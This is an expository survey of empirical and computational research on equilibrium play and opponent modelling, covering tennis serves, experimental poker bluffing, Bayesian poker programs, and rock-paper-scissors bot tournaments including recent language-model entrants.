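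Even with this much data, the men's success rates were consistent with equilibrium, but the women's were less so. Because the new test includes a random element, Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on each data set. For women's first serves, it rejected equal success rates on both sides in 45% of the runs. The deviations from equilibrium came from matches in which the receiver ranked below the median. Against higher-ranked women, servers did equally well on both sides. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men who return serve poorly seldom reach these tournaments because men's faster serves put them at such a disadvantage.

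Both men and women switched sides too often. For a server who uses each side equally, the estimates imply that a man who has just served to the right will serve there again 42% of the time, and a woman 34%. Better male players had a weaker habit of switching. Gauriot and colleagues estimated the chance of a repeat at about 49% for the world's top-ranked man and 39% for the man ranked 64th. They found no such relationship among women.

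### A dispute about the best players

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, concluded that even the best players are exploitable. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body, which earlier studies had left out, and allowed the players' choices and results to vary with the score and the directions of the two previous first serves. They also looked at the chance of winning a service game, the series of points in which one player serves. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. If all points are alike, a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of service games instead of 50%.

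Anderson and colleagues studied 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface in tennis, and rejected equilibrium play in every one. They estimated that Rafael Nadal, who won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, could win 91.5% by choosing serve directions better. If he had the same chance of winning every service point, that would mean winning about 71% of those points instead of 59%.

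An improvement that large is hard to believe in a sport where players can hire analysts. The estimate assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adjust, and Anderson and colleagues concede that the gains might disappear quickly once a receiver noticed the change. Picking the serve with the best record in each situation also favours serves that succeeded partly by luck. They tried to allow for this by testing their strategies on random variations of the estimated probabilities, but those variations were centred on the original estimates, so the check may not remove the whole error. Their evidence that elite servers miss opportunities is stronger than their evidence on the size of the gains.

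They also suggest that some of the switching may not be a mistake, even though it makes the order of the serves predictable. A receiver may find it easier to return a serve to the same place as the last one, which would give the server a good reason to change direction.

The evidence from other sports is mixed. Kovash and Levitt (2009) criticised earlier studies of athletes for using tests too weak to detect departures from equilibrium. Anderson and colleagues cite strong evidence against equilibrium play in American football and baseball. In baseball, Bhattacharya and Howard (2022) found that some types of pitch produced significantly better results than others.

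### Bluffing and calling

Success rates in tennis are only indirect evidence about poker. Rapoport and colleagues (1997), in *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, had 30 pairs of people play three small poker games. As in the one-bet game, only the bettor knew the hand. The bettors bluffed less often than at equilibrium, and the callers called too often. The callers' mistake was especially costly against these bettors, because someone who rarely bluffs usually has a winning hand when they bet.

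*Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013) reports a different result for bluffing. The study compared 42 students with no poker experience and 34 who had played online. Each player got one card from a deck of one ace and three kings. One player, the small blind, put in 1 chip before the deal, and the other, the big blind, put in 2. The small blind could fold or bet 3 more chips, and the big blind could then fold or call for 2. An ace won the pot, and two kings split it.

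At equilibrium, both players bet or call with every ace. The small blind also bluffs with half their kings, and the big blind calls with three-quarters of theirs. The small blind then wins an average of 1/8 of a chip per hand. Each pair played 200 hands for a $50 prize, alternating seats. A player's chance of winning the prize was proportional to their final number of chips.

| Players | Kings bet by the small blind | Kings called by the big blind |
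|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Experienced, all 200 hands | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Inexperienced, first 100 hands | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| Inexperienced, last 100 hands | 65.3% | 77.0% |

Both groups bluffed too much. The experienced players called at almost exactly the equilibrium rate, and the others called slightly too often but moved closer to it as they played. By the second half of the match, the two groups' average rates did not differ significantly.

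As in O'Neill's game, individual players differed widely from the average. In the first 100 hands, one experienced player bluffed with 40 of 41 kings and another with only 10 of 39. These habits lasted, as the same players bluffed with 35 of 42 and 9 of 32 in the second half. In the first half, 18 of the 34 experienced players bluffed at rates significantly different from equilibrium, and 17 of those bluffed too much.

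Patterns in the order of play were much weaker than in O'Neill's game. They showed up mainly when Van Essen and Wooders looked only at hands in which a player held a king, and an opponent doesn't know which hands those are. In the full sequence of bets and folds, they found no significant pattern, because the randomly dealt aces hid it. A habit of switching too often should therefore be harder to exploit in poker than in rock-paper-scissors or tennis.

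People bluffed too much in one experiment and too little in the other, so a poker player can't safely assume either about a stranger. Inexperienced players err more consistently by calling too much, which fits the usual advice to bluff less against weak players. However, the inexperienced players in Van Essen and Wooders's game had almost corrected this error after 100 hands.

### Whether skill carries over

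Athletes might learn to randomise in general, or only in their own sport. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported that Spanish professional footballers played O'Neill's card game in a laboratory just as equilibrium theory predicts. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) couldn't reproduce this with American professionals. Their footballers were further from equilibrium than students or professional poker players, and none of the footballers mentioned unprompted that the game reminded them of penalty kicks.

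Wooders (2010) also questioned the original data because the players' frequencies were closer to equilibrium than random play would produce. If a hundred people each toss a coin a hundred times, some will get 40 heads and others 60. If nearly everyone got 50, the results would not be random. The Spanish players may have been keeping their totals in balance, which a good opponent could exploit by tracking which choices were overdue.

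Van Essen and Wooders designed their game to resemble real poker, and players carried over some of their skill and their personal style. Sixteen of the experienced players supplied computer records of their online play, and those who put money into more pots online also bluffed more in the experiment. On average, a player who chose to play 10 percentage points more of their hands online than another player bluffed with about 10 percentage points more of their kings, after allowing for experience and one other measure of aggression. The sample is small, but it suggests that an opponent's record in one game can be useful in a similar one. It also means that experienced players bring habits to a new game that have nothing to do with its equilibrium.

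### Do people use each other's biases?

A bias can survive if nobody takes advantage of it. In O'Neill's experiment, one second player chose the joker in 76 of the 105 rounds. The first player could have won all 76 by playing the joker every time, but played it only 35 times and won 44 rounds overall, barely more than the 42 expected at equilibrium. In another pair, the first player chose the joker only 17 times. Against those choices, the second player would have won 88 rounds by always playing the joker, but won only 58, fewer than the 63 expected at equilibrium.

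These are the two most extreme players in the experiment, and both would probably have changed their habits if their opponents had started winning every round. Even so, their opponents missed a great deal of profit. Brown and Rosenthal found that several players responded to past moves, which suggests that people do look for patterns, though they may not find the right ones.

The callers in Van Essen and Wooders's game also earned less than they could have. When small blinds bluff with 65.6% of their kings, calling with a king earns an average of 0.27 chips and folding earns nothing, so the big blind should always call. But the experienced players folded a quarter of their kings, which is the right frequency against a balanced opponent but not against these small blinds, who bluffed too often. Only one experienced player called every time, and that player was facing someone who bluffed too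 much.

This also helps to explain why the experienced players didn't bluff less as the match went on. As in the one-bet game, a player loses nothing by bluffing too often against someone who calls at the equilibrium rate. Calling near that rate protected the callers, but it also gave the bluffers no reason to bluff less.

Tennis receivers seem to do better. If a male receiver regularly guarded the wrong side, servers' success rates would show it, and in Gauriot and colleagues' data they don't. This could be because some receivers adjust during a match or because those who don't adjust never reach this level, and success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

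### How much the biases are worth

In Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment, the best response to the average player's frequencies would be to play paper every time. With 1 chip at stake, that would earn only about 0.04 chips per round, a sixth of what it would earn against the opponent who plays rock half the time.

The average bluffing bias in Van Essen and Wooders's game is also small. Against someone who bluffs with 65.6% of their kings, a big blind who always calls wins about 0.04 chips more per hand than one who plays the equilibrium strategy. If the players alternate seats, that comes to about 1 big blind per 100 hands, a fifth of what a strong professional aims to win at limit hold'em.

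Some individual players can be exploited for much more. The experienced player who bluffed with 40 of 41 kings gave up as much as 3 big blinds per 100 hands, and the one who bluffed with 10 of 39 gave up as much as 4.6. In this game, bluffing too little costs three times as much as bluffing too much by the same number of percentage points. This is because the big blind exploits too much bluffing by calling with the quarter of kings they would otherwise fold, and too little by folding the three-quarters they would otherwise call with. Real poker has many more decisions, so a player with several such habits could lose far more in total.

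The tennis players' switching habit falls somewhere between these cases. In Walker and Wooders's example, a receiver could exploit it by always guarding the side the last serve didn't go to. A server who used each side equally and repeated a direction 42% of the time, like the average man, would then win about 63% of points instead of 65%. With a repeat rate of 34%, the average for women, the server would win 61%. About one percentage point of each reduction comes from the equal split, because the equilibrium in that example is to serve left 53% of the time.

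So in these games a player earns little more by modelling the average person than by playing the equilibrium, but can earn a lot by modelling a particular opponent. This supports the Bayesian's interest in individual opponents, but gives little reason to deviate far from equilibrium against strangers. How quickly a player can learn an opponent's habits therefore matters at least as much as how far those habits depart from equilibrium.

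The largest gap in the evidence concerns ordinary poker. The online records Van Essen and Wooders collected show a player's own cards even in hands that ended with a fold. Similar records from thousands of players would reveal how often people bluff in each type of situation and whether they keep the same habits for months, but not how long a bias lasts once someone starts to exploit it. To measure that, researchers would need experiments like the field trials Anderson and colleagues propose for tennis serves, in which one player changes strategy partway through a match.

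## Can a bias be learned before the match ends?

A player can profit from an opponent's bias only by finding it while there are still hands left to play. Hoehn (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game*, expects most matches against people to be short, perhaps only 50 or 100 hands. In that time, the player has to build a good enough opponent model to act on from a record of bets, calls and folds.

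### Counting calls and folds

The simplest opponent model is a count. In the one-bet game, the bettor sees every call and fold, and the caller's decision doesn't depend on any hidden card. The bettor can therefore estimate the calling rate by dividing the number of calls by the number of bets. If the caller has faced n bets and called a share r of them, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is approximately

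r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. The formula assumes that every bet has the same chance of a call, independently of the others, and approximates the exact probabilities with a normal curve.

The equilibrium calling rate is 2/3. The 95% interval excludes that rate after about 13 bets if the observed rate is 40%, and after about 207 bets if it is 60%. With small samples, the approximation excludes 2/3 slightly too soon. A caller at equilibrium would call five or fewer of 13 bets 3.5% of the time, but a 95% interval should allow only 2.5% for errors in that direction.

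An equilibrium bettor bets two-thirds of the hands they play in the betting seat. If the players alternate seats, seeing 13 bets takes about 39 hands and seeing 207 takes about 620. A short match is therefore long enough to confirm the larger bias but not the smaller one.

Against someone who calls a share c of bets, always bluffing earns 2/3 − c chips per hand more than equilibrium play. Halving the gap between c and 2/3 halves this profit and roughly quadruples the number of bets needed to confirm the bias.

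If the caller's habits are fixed, though, the bettor doesn't need to wait for that much evidence. Suppose the caller's true calling rate is 60%, and the bettor watches 13 bets, then always bluffs if the caller called fewer than 2/3 of them and never bluffs otherwise. The bettor will choose correctly 65% of the time, gaining 0.067 chips per hand, and will lose 0.033 chips per hand the rest of the time. The average gain is about 0.03 chips per hand, nearly half of what the bettor would gain by knowing the true rate. A strict standard of proof is more useful against an opponent who might exploit a wrong guess. Li and Huang's program was slow to confirm biases because it used such a standard.

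### Cards the opponent never shows

Modelling the bettor is harder, because a successful bluff normally stays hidden. Ganzfried (2025) points out in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that a player can keep a separate count for each of the opponent's decisions when everything is visible. But when a poker hand ends in a fold, the player doesn't know which count to increase.

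Counting only the hands that reach showdown underestimates how often a bettor bluffs, because it misses the bluffs that make the caller fold. In six typical hands, an equilibrium bettor has three losing hands, bluffs with one and checks two. A caller who calls two-thirds of bets sees both checked hands but, on average, only two-thirds of a bluff. Bluffs therefore make up a quarter of the losing hands the caller sees, although the bettor bluffs with a third of all losing hands. If the caller calls only 40% of bets, the share seen falls to a sixth. A caller who folds too much therefore sees few bluffs, which makes folding seem correct.

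But hidden hands still provide evidence, because the player knows how likely each hand was in the deal. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes' Bluff*, showed how to use it. Their method starts with a prior, which is a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, and updates it after every hand:

- If the opponent's cards are visible, multiply together the probabilities that the strategy would take each of the observed actions with those cards.
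- If the cards stay hidden, do the same calculation for every hand the opponent could hold, and add up the results, weighting each hand by its chance of being dealt.
- Multiply the result by the strategy's previous probability, then rescale so that the probabilities of all the strategies add up to 1.

For example, suppose a bettor in the one-bet game is either cautious, bluffing with 20% of losing hands, or wild, bluffing with 80%. Both types always bet their winning hands, and the caller initially thinks each type is equally likely. The cautious bettor bets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of hands, and the wild one bets 90%. If the bettor bets and the caller folds, the caller's estimate of the chance that the bettor is wild rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 60%.

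| What the caller sees | Probability if cautious | Probability if wild | Chance of wild afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bet, with the hand hidden after a fold | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% |
| A bet, with a losing hand shown after a call | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| A bet, with a winning hand shown after a call | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A check, with a losing hand shown | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |

A bet makes the caller more suspicious if the bettor's hand is never shown, but seeing a winning hand after a call leaves that suspicion unchanged, because both types of bettor bet winning hands equally often.

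Even one observation can change the best response. At even odds, a third of the bettor's bets are bluffs, so the caller should call. After seeing one check, the caller expects only 24% of bets to be bluffs, below the 25% that makes calling worthwhile, and should fold. If the bettor bets on the next hand and the caller folds without seeing the cards, the expected share of bluffs rises to 27%, and the caller should go back to calling.

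A program that uses only raw frequencies might not recover in this way. Southey and colleagues compared their method with Vexbot, an earlier program that had no prior. Vexbot could form a model in which its opponent always had the winning hand at showdown. It would then fold so often that it never reached the showdowns that could correct the model.

### Loki

*Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) describes Loki, one of the first poker programs to model its opponents. Loki played limit hold'em with up to ten players. Because it couldn't see its opponents' cards, it kept a weight, for each opponent, for every pair of cards that opponent might hold. There are 1,081 possible pairs after the first three shared cards appear.

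Loki adjusted the weights to fit each action the opponent took. In an example from Billings and colleagues, the shared cards are a three, a four and a jack, and the opponent bets. The opponent's record suggests that they usually bet here only with a hand of at least moderate strength. A queen and a ten were a good holding before the shared cards appeared but are weak now, so Loki cuts their weight from 0.90 to 0.01. An ace and a jack, which make a strong pair with the shared jack, keep their full weight of 1.

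Loki counted an opponent's actions in 36 categories, defined by the action, its cost and the round of betting. It blended these counts with default frequencies until it had 20 observations of a situation, then relied on the counts alone (Papp, 1998). It didn't use the cards that opponents revealed at showdown.

In one test, a copy of Loki with opponent modelling played 100,000 hands against nine copies of a basic version at $2/$4 stakes. It won about $5,000, or 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands. But the basic versions all played the same fixed style, which made them easy to model. Results against people on the internet were inconclusive because they depended heavily on luck and on who was playing. Billings and colleagues had already noticed that some human opponents spotted patterns in the program's play and adjusted to them.

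### How much to believe at the start

A player can treat a prior as a set of imaginary observations. For example, a bettor who expects an opponent to call 80% of bets could start with 16 calls in 20 imaginary bets, then add the real calls and bets to these totals.

If the opponent actually calls 40% of bets, the bettor's estimate will typically fall below 2/3 once there are more than half as many real bets as imaginary bets in the prior. This takes about 10 real bets if the prior contains 20 imaginary ones, but only one or two if it contains 2. A weak prior does less damage if it is wrong, but a few unlucky observations can more easily outweigh it even if it is accurate.

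Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, tested whether a bias could be learned within a 200-hand match of Kuhn's three-card poker. Priors given the weight of 2 observations did clearly better than priors given the weight of 20, and a strong prior that was far from the opponent's true strategy did worst.

Southey and colleagues used a weak prior for Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, with separate beliefs about every situation. Before each 200-hand match, their program drew 1,000 strategies at random from the prior, and during the match it updated only the probabilities of those strategies. Against opponents drawn from the same prior, the program did better than Vexbot, and two versions reached a steady winning rate within ten hands. But Southey and colleagues acknowledge that facing such opponents is the best possible case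 for a Bayesian.

Separate beliefs about every situation don't work in full hold'em, because a player almost never sees exactly the same situation twice. An expert instead designed a prior that described a whole strategy with a few numbers, such as how often the opponent bluffed compared with equilibrium. A bluff in one situation then counted as evidence about bluffing in others. Over 200 hands, a program using this prior did about as well as Vexbot.

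### Learning the opponent's habits or learning what works

Hoehn and colleagues compared two ways of finding a good reply. Their program always acted first in Kuhn's game. If the second player avoids obvious blunders, their strategy depends only on how often they call a bet with the middle card and how often they bluff with the lowest card after the first player passes. One version of the program estimated these two frequencies and calculated the best response. The other tried seven strategies of its own, without modelling the opponent, and gradually favoured the ones that won most.

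Estimating the two numbers was much faster. Against a typical test opponent, it came close to the highest possible win rate after about 200 hands, while the other version still hadn't after 900. Against most other opponents, even the faster method took several hundred hands, although the game has only three cards and the opponents never changed strategy.

The one-bet game helps explain the difference. If an opponent calls 40% of the time, counting their responses to 13 bets is enough to show that they call less than 2/3 of the time. A bettor who looked only at winnings would need about 100 hands to show that always bluffing earns more than 4/3 chips per hand, because winnings also depend on who gets the good cards.

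The program could profit from an imperfect model of its opponent. Hoehn and colleagues had it gather information about the opponent up to a chosen hand, then exploit what it had learned for the rest of the match. Switching at about hand 50 gave close to the best total for every match length they tried, up to 400 hands, and worked well against all six test opponents. This usually earned more than playing the equilibrium throughout.

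### Starting from equilibrium

A player who knows nothing about an opponent can use the equilibrium as the prior, as Harsanyi's argument suggests. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, built a program for heads-up limit hold'em on this principle. For each sequence of public actions, it estimated how often the opponent would take a particular action as

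(5 × equilibrium frequency + number of times observed) / (5 + number of observations)

The estimate counts the equilibrium strategy as five observations, so the opponent's actual play has equal weight once it has been observed five times. If an equilibrium player would raise 50% of the time and the opponent has raised 3 times out of 10, the estimated raising frequency is (2.5 + 3) / 15, or about 37%.

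The program also had to infer which hands the opponent was raising with, without seeing any cards. If the opponent raised less often than an equilibrium player, the program assumed that they had stopped raising with the weakest hands an equilibrium player would raise. This is a cautious guess because it assumes the opponent chooses sensibly.

In each match of 3,000 hands, the program played a near-equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands while it collected data. It then played a best response to its model of the opponent, which it updated every 50 hands. The table gives win rates in big blinds per 100 hands. The last three opponents had entered computer poker competitions.

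| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | With opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 64.6 | 71.9 |
| Always calls | 58.2 | 93.0 |
| Always raises | 79.1 | 139.1 |
| Acts at random | 85.4 | 176.9 |
| GUS2 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 66.5 | 115.6 |
| Tommybot | 55.2 | 105.4 |

These figures include the first 1,000 hands, before the program began using its opponent model, so its win rate afterwards was higher. Against Dr. Sahbak, it must have averaged about 140 big blinds per 100 hands over the last 2,000. But Ganzfried and Sandholm chose the three competition programs because those programs had performed worst in their competitions. They suggest keeping to the equilibrium strategy against strong opponents, since a best response to the model might itself be highly exploitable.

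Another safeguard is to test whether the opponent is departing from equilibrium. The test in Ganzfried's *Nonparametric Strategy Test* checks both the frequencies of an opponent's choices and their order, and the player starts exploiting only if the opponent fails either check. Ganzfried applied it to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. It rejected uniform random play for 195 of them. The order check caught 178 people and the frequency check only 27, with 10 failing both.

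Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 people were following the uniform strategy, but 50 rounds are too few to establish that. An opponent who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly has about a 50% chance of passing the frequency check. The test also works only if every choice is visible, and Ganzfried leaves games with hidden information for future work.

### Updating exactly when the cards stay hidden

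Southey and colleagues had to approximate the Bayesian update by sampling strategies. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives an exact update for a small game. The opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a jack and makes a big or a small bet. The player always holds a queen and can call or fold.

In their example, the player's prior is equivalent to having seen the opponent make a big bet with 10 kings out of 13 and with 4 jacks out of 13. The estimated chance of a big bet with a jack is therefore 4/13, or 0.308. Suppose the opponent now makes a big bet. If the player sees a jack, the estimate rises to 5/14, or 0.357. If the card stays hidden, there is only a 29% chance that it was a jack, so the new estimate is

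0.29 × 0.357 + 0.71 × 0.308 = 0.322

A hidden card therefore moves the estimate by less than a third as much as a visible jack.

In Ganzfried and Sun's experiments, watching 25 hands without seeing the opponent's cards didn't improve on playing from the prior alone. A player who knew only the prior averaged about 0 dollars per hand, compared with −0.375 for equilibrium play and about 0.50 for a best response to the opponent's true strategy. They conclude that a program needs to see some of the opponent's cards to learn more than its prior contains.

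Whether hidden hands are useful depends on what the player already knows about how opponents play. The caller in the one-bet game could learn from hidden bets because the caller knew that both types of bettor always bet their winning hands, so any extra bets had to be bluffs. A player whose prior treated kings and jacks exactly alike could not learn from any number of hidden bets which card the opponent preferred to bet with.

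When a player models its opponent using a small sample of possible strategies, more data can make its results worse. With only 10 sampled strategies, the approximate Bayesian player's average result fell from −0.07 dollars per hand before any observations to −0.31 after 100. Ganzfried's 2025 paper explains how this sort of failure can happen. The method assumes that the opponent uses one of the sampled strategies throughout, so as evidence accumulates it usually settles on one of them, even if none is right.

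In one of Ganzfried's examples, a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays each move with equal probability. The player has sampled three possible strategies whose average is exactly uniform, but after enough rounds becomes certain that the opponent is using the one that plays rock only 20% of the time. Ganzfried instead proposes searching all possible strategies for the one that best fits the prior and the observations. If the observations are informative enough, this estimate approaches the opponent's true strategy, provided that strategy doesn't change.

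In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (November 2026), Nguyen, Seo and Wang proposed a faster version of this search and a method that uses a library of known playing styles. The library method estimates how often the opponent picks each style, assuming that they pick one at random for each hand.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much less each method earned than a best response to the opponent's true strategy. On their scale, 1 is the loss from assuming that the opponent chooses all actions equally often. When the library contained the right styles, the library method's loss at Leduc hold'em fell below 0.01 within 110 hands. When it didn't, the search without a library had an average loss of 0.49 and Ganzfried's method 0.54. The other methods ranged from 1.6 to 3.9, so a badly chosen library was worse than assuming random play.

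The search without a library eventually produces a good model, but it needs far more data. Its loss was between 0.02 and 0.06 with 100 observed hands for each of the opponent's decision points, which in Leduc means well over 10,000 hands.

Nguyen and colleagues also show that the player doesn't always need to tell two opponent strategies apart. If the two would look the same however the player played, any strategy the player chose would earn as much against one as against the other.

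### Opponents who change

All of these methods assume the opponent's strategy is fixed. Southey and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and Hoehn warns that a change of strategy can make a good model useless or even harmful.

A bettor might always bluff against an opponent who calls 40% of the first 100 bets and 90% after that. If the bettor counts every bet equally, the overall calling rate won't pass 2/3 until about 114 bets after the change. By then, the bettor will have lost all 27 chips that always bluffing had gained over equilibrium play.

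The usual remedy is to give recent hands more weight or to ignore old ones. A bettor who looks only at the last 30 bets would react after about 17 and lose about 4 chips. But 30 bets are a small sample, so against someone who steadily calls 60% of bets, the estimate would be on the wrong side of 2/3 roughly a quarter of the time. A shorter memory helps only if opponents change often enough to outweigh the less accurate estimates. The bettor also can't tell whether an opponent's habits have drifted or the opponent has changed them to mislead.

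### Which situations to count together

Combining similar situations gives a player more data on an opponent, but it can hide a bias. For example, an opponent might call 90% of bets after winning the previous hand and 43% after losing it. If these situations are equally common, the overall rate is about 2/3, which looks like equilibrium play. A bettor who counted them separately could never bluff after the opponent's wins, always bluff after their losses, and gain an average of about 0.18 chips per hand.

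Billings and colleagues acknowledge that Loki's 36 categories left out relevant context, such as the combination of actions within a round of betting. But splitting the data further slows learning, because dividing bets evenly among ten situations makes each count grow ten times more slowly.

Norris and Watson, in *A Statistical Exploitation Module for Texas Hold'em*, describe a program that plays a near-equilibrium strategy by default and tracks only specific situations that come up often and that many players handle badly. For example, it measures how often an opponent who made the last raise before the shared cards appeared bets again once they do. When the program has enough observations to show a mistake, it uses a reply that an expert designed in advance.

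In tests against imitations of six competition programs, the method improved results against all six, including the strongest. The comparison covered only the hands in which the program used one of these replies, so it doesn't show how much the program's overall win rate rose. The imitations also never changed strategy, and the program had no way to discount old data.

Online players use similar statistics. Norris and Watson describe displays that record every hand an opponent plays and show how often the opponent takes particular actions. If the records carry over between sessions and the opponent keeps the same habits, a short match is less of an obstacle.

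### The cost of exploring

In the one-bet game, the bettor learns about the caller for free, because the caller visibly calls or folds after every bet. The caller often has to call to see the bettor's hand, and loses 1 chip each time that hand wins. Calling repeatedly is therefore expensive against someone who never bluffs.

A program can also lose money by not exploring. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program played a near-equilibrium strategy for 1,000 hands against an opponent who always raised, but that strategy seldom raised repeatedly on the last card. At hand 1,006, the program held a very weak hand and had only its prior to predict how the opponent would respond to such raises. According to the prior, the opponent would fold weak hands, so the program kept raising and lost a large pot. Its win rate against this opponent fell for several hundred hands before it began to recover.

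Hoehn and colleagues tested an exploring strategy for Kuhn's game, designed to force as many showdowns as possible. It always bets with the lowest card, always calls with the middle card and bets half the time with the highest. One of their test opponents calls with the middle card 75% of the time and bluffs with the lowest 80% of the time. With an opening stake of 1 chip, the exploring strategy loses about 0.11 chips per hand to this opponent, while equilibrium play loses 0.06. Over fifty hands, exploring loses about 3 chips more than equilibrium play. The best response wins 0.10 chips per hand, about 0.16 more than equilibrium play, so a player who has identified it recovers those 3 chips in fewer than 20 hands.

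A player can sometimes explore without leaving equilibrium. The first player in Kuhn's game has many equilibrium strategies, but the one that never bluffs also never makes the opening bet, so a player using it never learns how often the opponent calls. Bluffing as often as equilibrium allows makes the opponent face many more decisions that reveal their habits. Hoehn and colleagues found that equilibrium strategies with frequent opening bets led to faster learning against every opponent they tried.

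## What happens when both players try to predict each other?

A player who adjusts to an opponent's habits creates new habits, which an observant opponent can adjust to in turn. Repeated rock-paper-scissors shows this more clearly than poker does, because both players see every choice and the only equilibrium is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Any move that beats a predicted choice loses to another, so an opponent can punish every attempt at exploitation.

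### Billings's tournaments

Darse Billings, one of the researchers who built Loki, ran two tournaments for rock-paper-scissors programs, in 1999 and 2000. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and in each round a program scored 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. The programs could see both sides' earlier moves in the match, but they didn't know who they were playing and couldn't carry information from one match to another.

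In an online discussion before the first tournament (Billings, 1999, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*), Billings refused to accept the uniform strategy as an entry. He told entrants that it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack" because it can't exploit weaker programs. He also announced that the field would include some deliberately weak programs, which he later called "dummy bots".

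One of these, freqbot2, plays whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move so far. This works well against someone who plays rock half the time, but an opponent who knows the rule can win every round. The program opens with rock, so the opponent plays paper. The opponent then plays rock twice, scissors twice and paper twice, repeating this sequence until the match ends. Each move beats freqbot2's reply to the earlier ones, even though the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

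Some participants in the discussion doubted that the tournament would measure skill. Randolph Jones called it a "crap-shoot" because any program that doesn't play at random must be predictable to some other program. Billings answered that strong programs would win against a large field whatever its exact composition. David desJardins asked why, in that case, the tournament needed weak programs at all.

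### Iocaine Powder and Greenberg

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first tournament. According to the tournament report, quoted in Boing Boing (2002), it won all 25 runs of the open event, which ranked programs by total points. It also came first in all six sets of a second event, "Best of the Best", from which Billings had planned to eliminate the weakest programs in stages.

The program takes its name from a poison in *The Princess Bride*, in which a character tries to work out which cup is poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent expects. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, summarise how it works. In each round, the program goes through these steps:

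1. Predict the opponent's next move in several ways. One method guesses at random, and another counts how often the opponent has played each move. Others look for earlier points in the match where the latest moves were the same as now, and check what came next.
2. Turn each prediction into three possible replies. If the prediction is rock, the obvious reply is paper. An opponent who anticipates paper will play scissors, which makes rock the right reply. An opponent who anticipates that will play paper, which makes scissors the right reply. Another step of reasoning leads back to paper, so three replies are enough.
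3. Do the same from the opponent's side. The program applies each prediction method to its own past moves, to find out what an opponent using that method would expect. This gives three more replies.
4. Check how well each combination of prediction method and level of reasoning would have done in earlier rounds, including rounds in which the program played something else.
5. Play the reply from the combination with the best record.

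The program doesn't have to decide in advance how clever its opponent is. Against freqbot2, for example, it can count its own past moves, work out which one freqbot2 will try to beat, and play the move that beats freqbot2's reply. This combination soon has the best record.

Random guessing is also a defence. It breaks even on average, so if an opponent starts to outguess all the other methods, random guessing will have the best record and the program will fall back on it. Schauenberg (2006), in *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker*, similarly concluded from the tournaments that equilibrium play couldn't win them but gave programs a way to stop losing to a better opponent.

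Egnor published Iocaine Powder's source code, and entrants in the second tournament could test their own programs against it. ICGA's *Roshambo* lists Iocaine Powder third in that tournament, behind Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg and Doug Meserve's Meminator. Greenberg extended Iocaine Powder with more prediction methods, which searched the record of past moves in more sophisticated ways. Its other improvements are less clear. Its source code is public but has no documentation, according to Bédard-Couture and Kharma's *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*.

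### Replaying the tournaments

Lanctot and colleagues collected 43 programs from the tournaments, 25 entries and 18 supplied by the organiser, and had every pair play 1,000 matches. They ranked each program by its average winnings per match minus its average loss to the program that beat it most heavily.

| Program | Average winnings per 1,000 rounds | Largest average loss to any program | Rank out of 43 |
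|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 | 3 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 | 7 |
| Uniform strategy | 0 | 1.2 | 17 |
| RussRocker4 | 172 | 530 | 29 |
| freqbot2 | −342 | 999 | 39 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | 42 |

The uniform strategy would rank only 27th on winnings alone. It lost 1.2 points by chance, since no opponent can have an advantage over it.

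Greenberg and Iocaine Powder won a lot against this field while risking very little. RussRocker4 did not manage this, but McCracken and Bowling's limit on risk nearly eliminated its losses to Iocaine Powder.

However, the largest loss in the table is only the worst result against the other 42 programs. Lanctot and colleagues also trained learning programs to exploit each of the 43. On average, a program's worst loss to another tournament program was about three-quarters of its loss to the best exploiter trained against it. An opponent designed to beat Greenberg might therefore win by more than the table shows.

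### Later learning programs

In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues tested several learning methods against the same field. The most successful, PopRL, trained against the 43 programs to learn to exploit them, and against a copy of itself to avoid becoming too exploitable. They based this mixture partly on the restricted Nash response. Another method used the language model Chinchilla, without any training on the game, to predict the opponent's next move from a list of past moves, then played whatever beat the prediction.

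In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write rock-paper-scissors programs, each of which had to do well against a mixture of the earlier ones. They also repeated the prediction test with a newer language model, Gemma 3.

| Method | Year of test | Average winnings | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopRL | 2023 | 258 | 11 |
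| Chinchilla, predicting moves | 2023 | 201 | 46 |
| Gemma 3, predicting moves | 2026 | 193 | 67 |
| Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, best combined score | 2026 | 160 | 38 |
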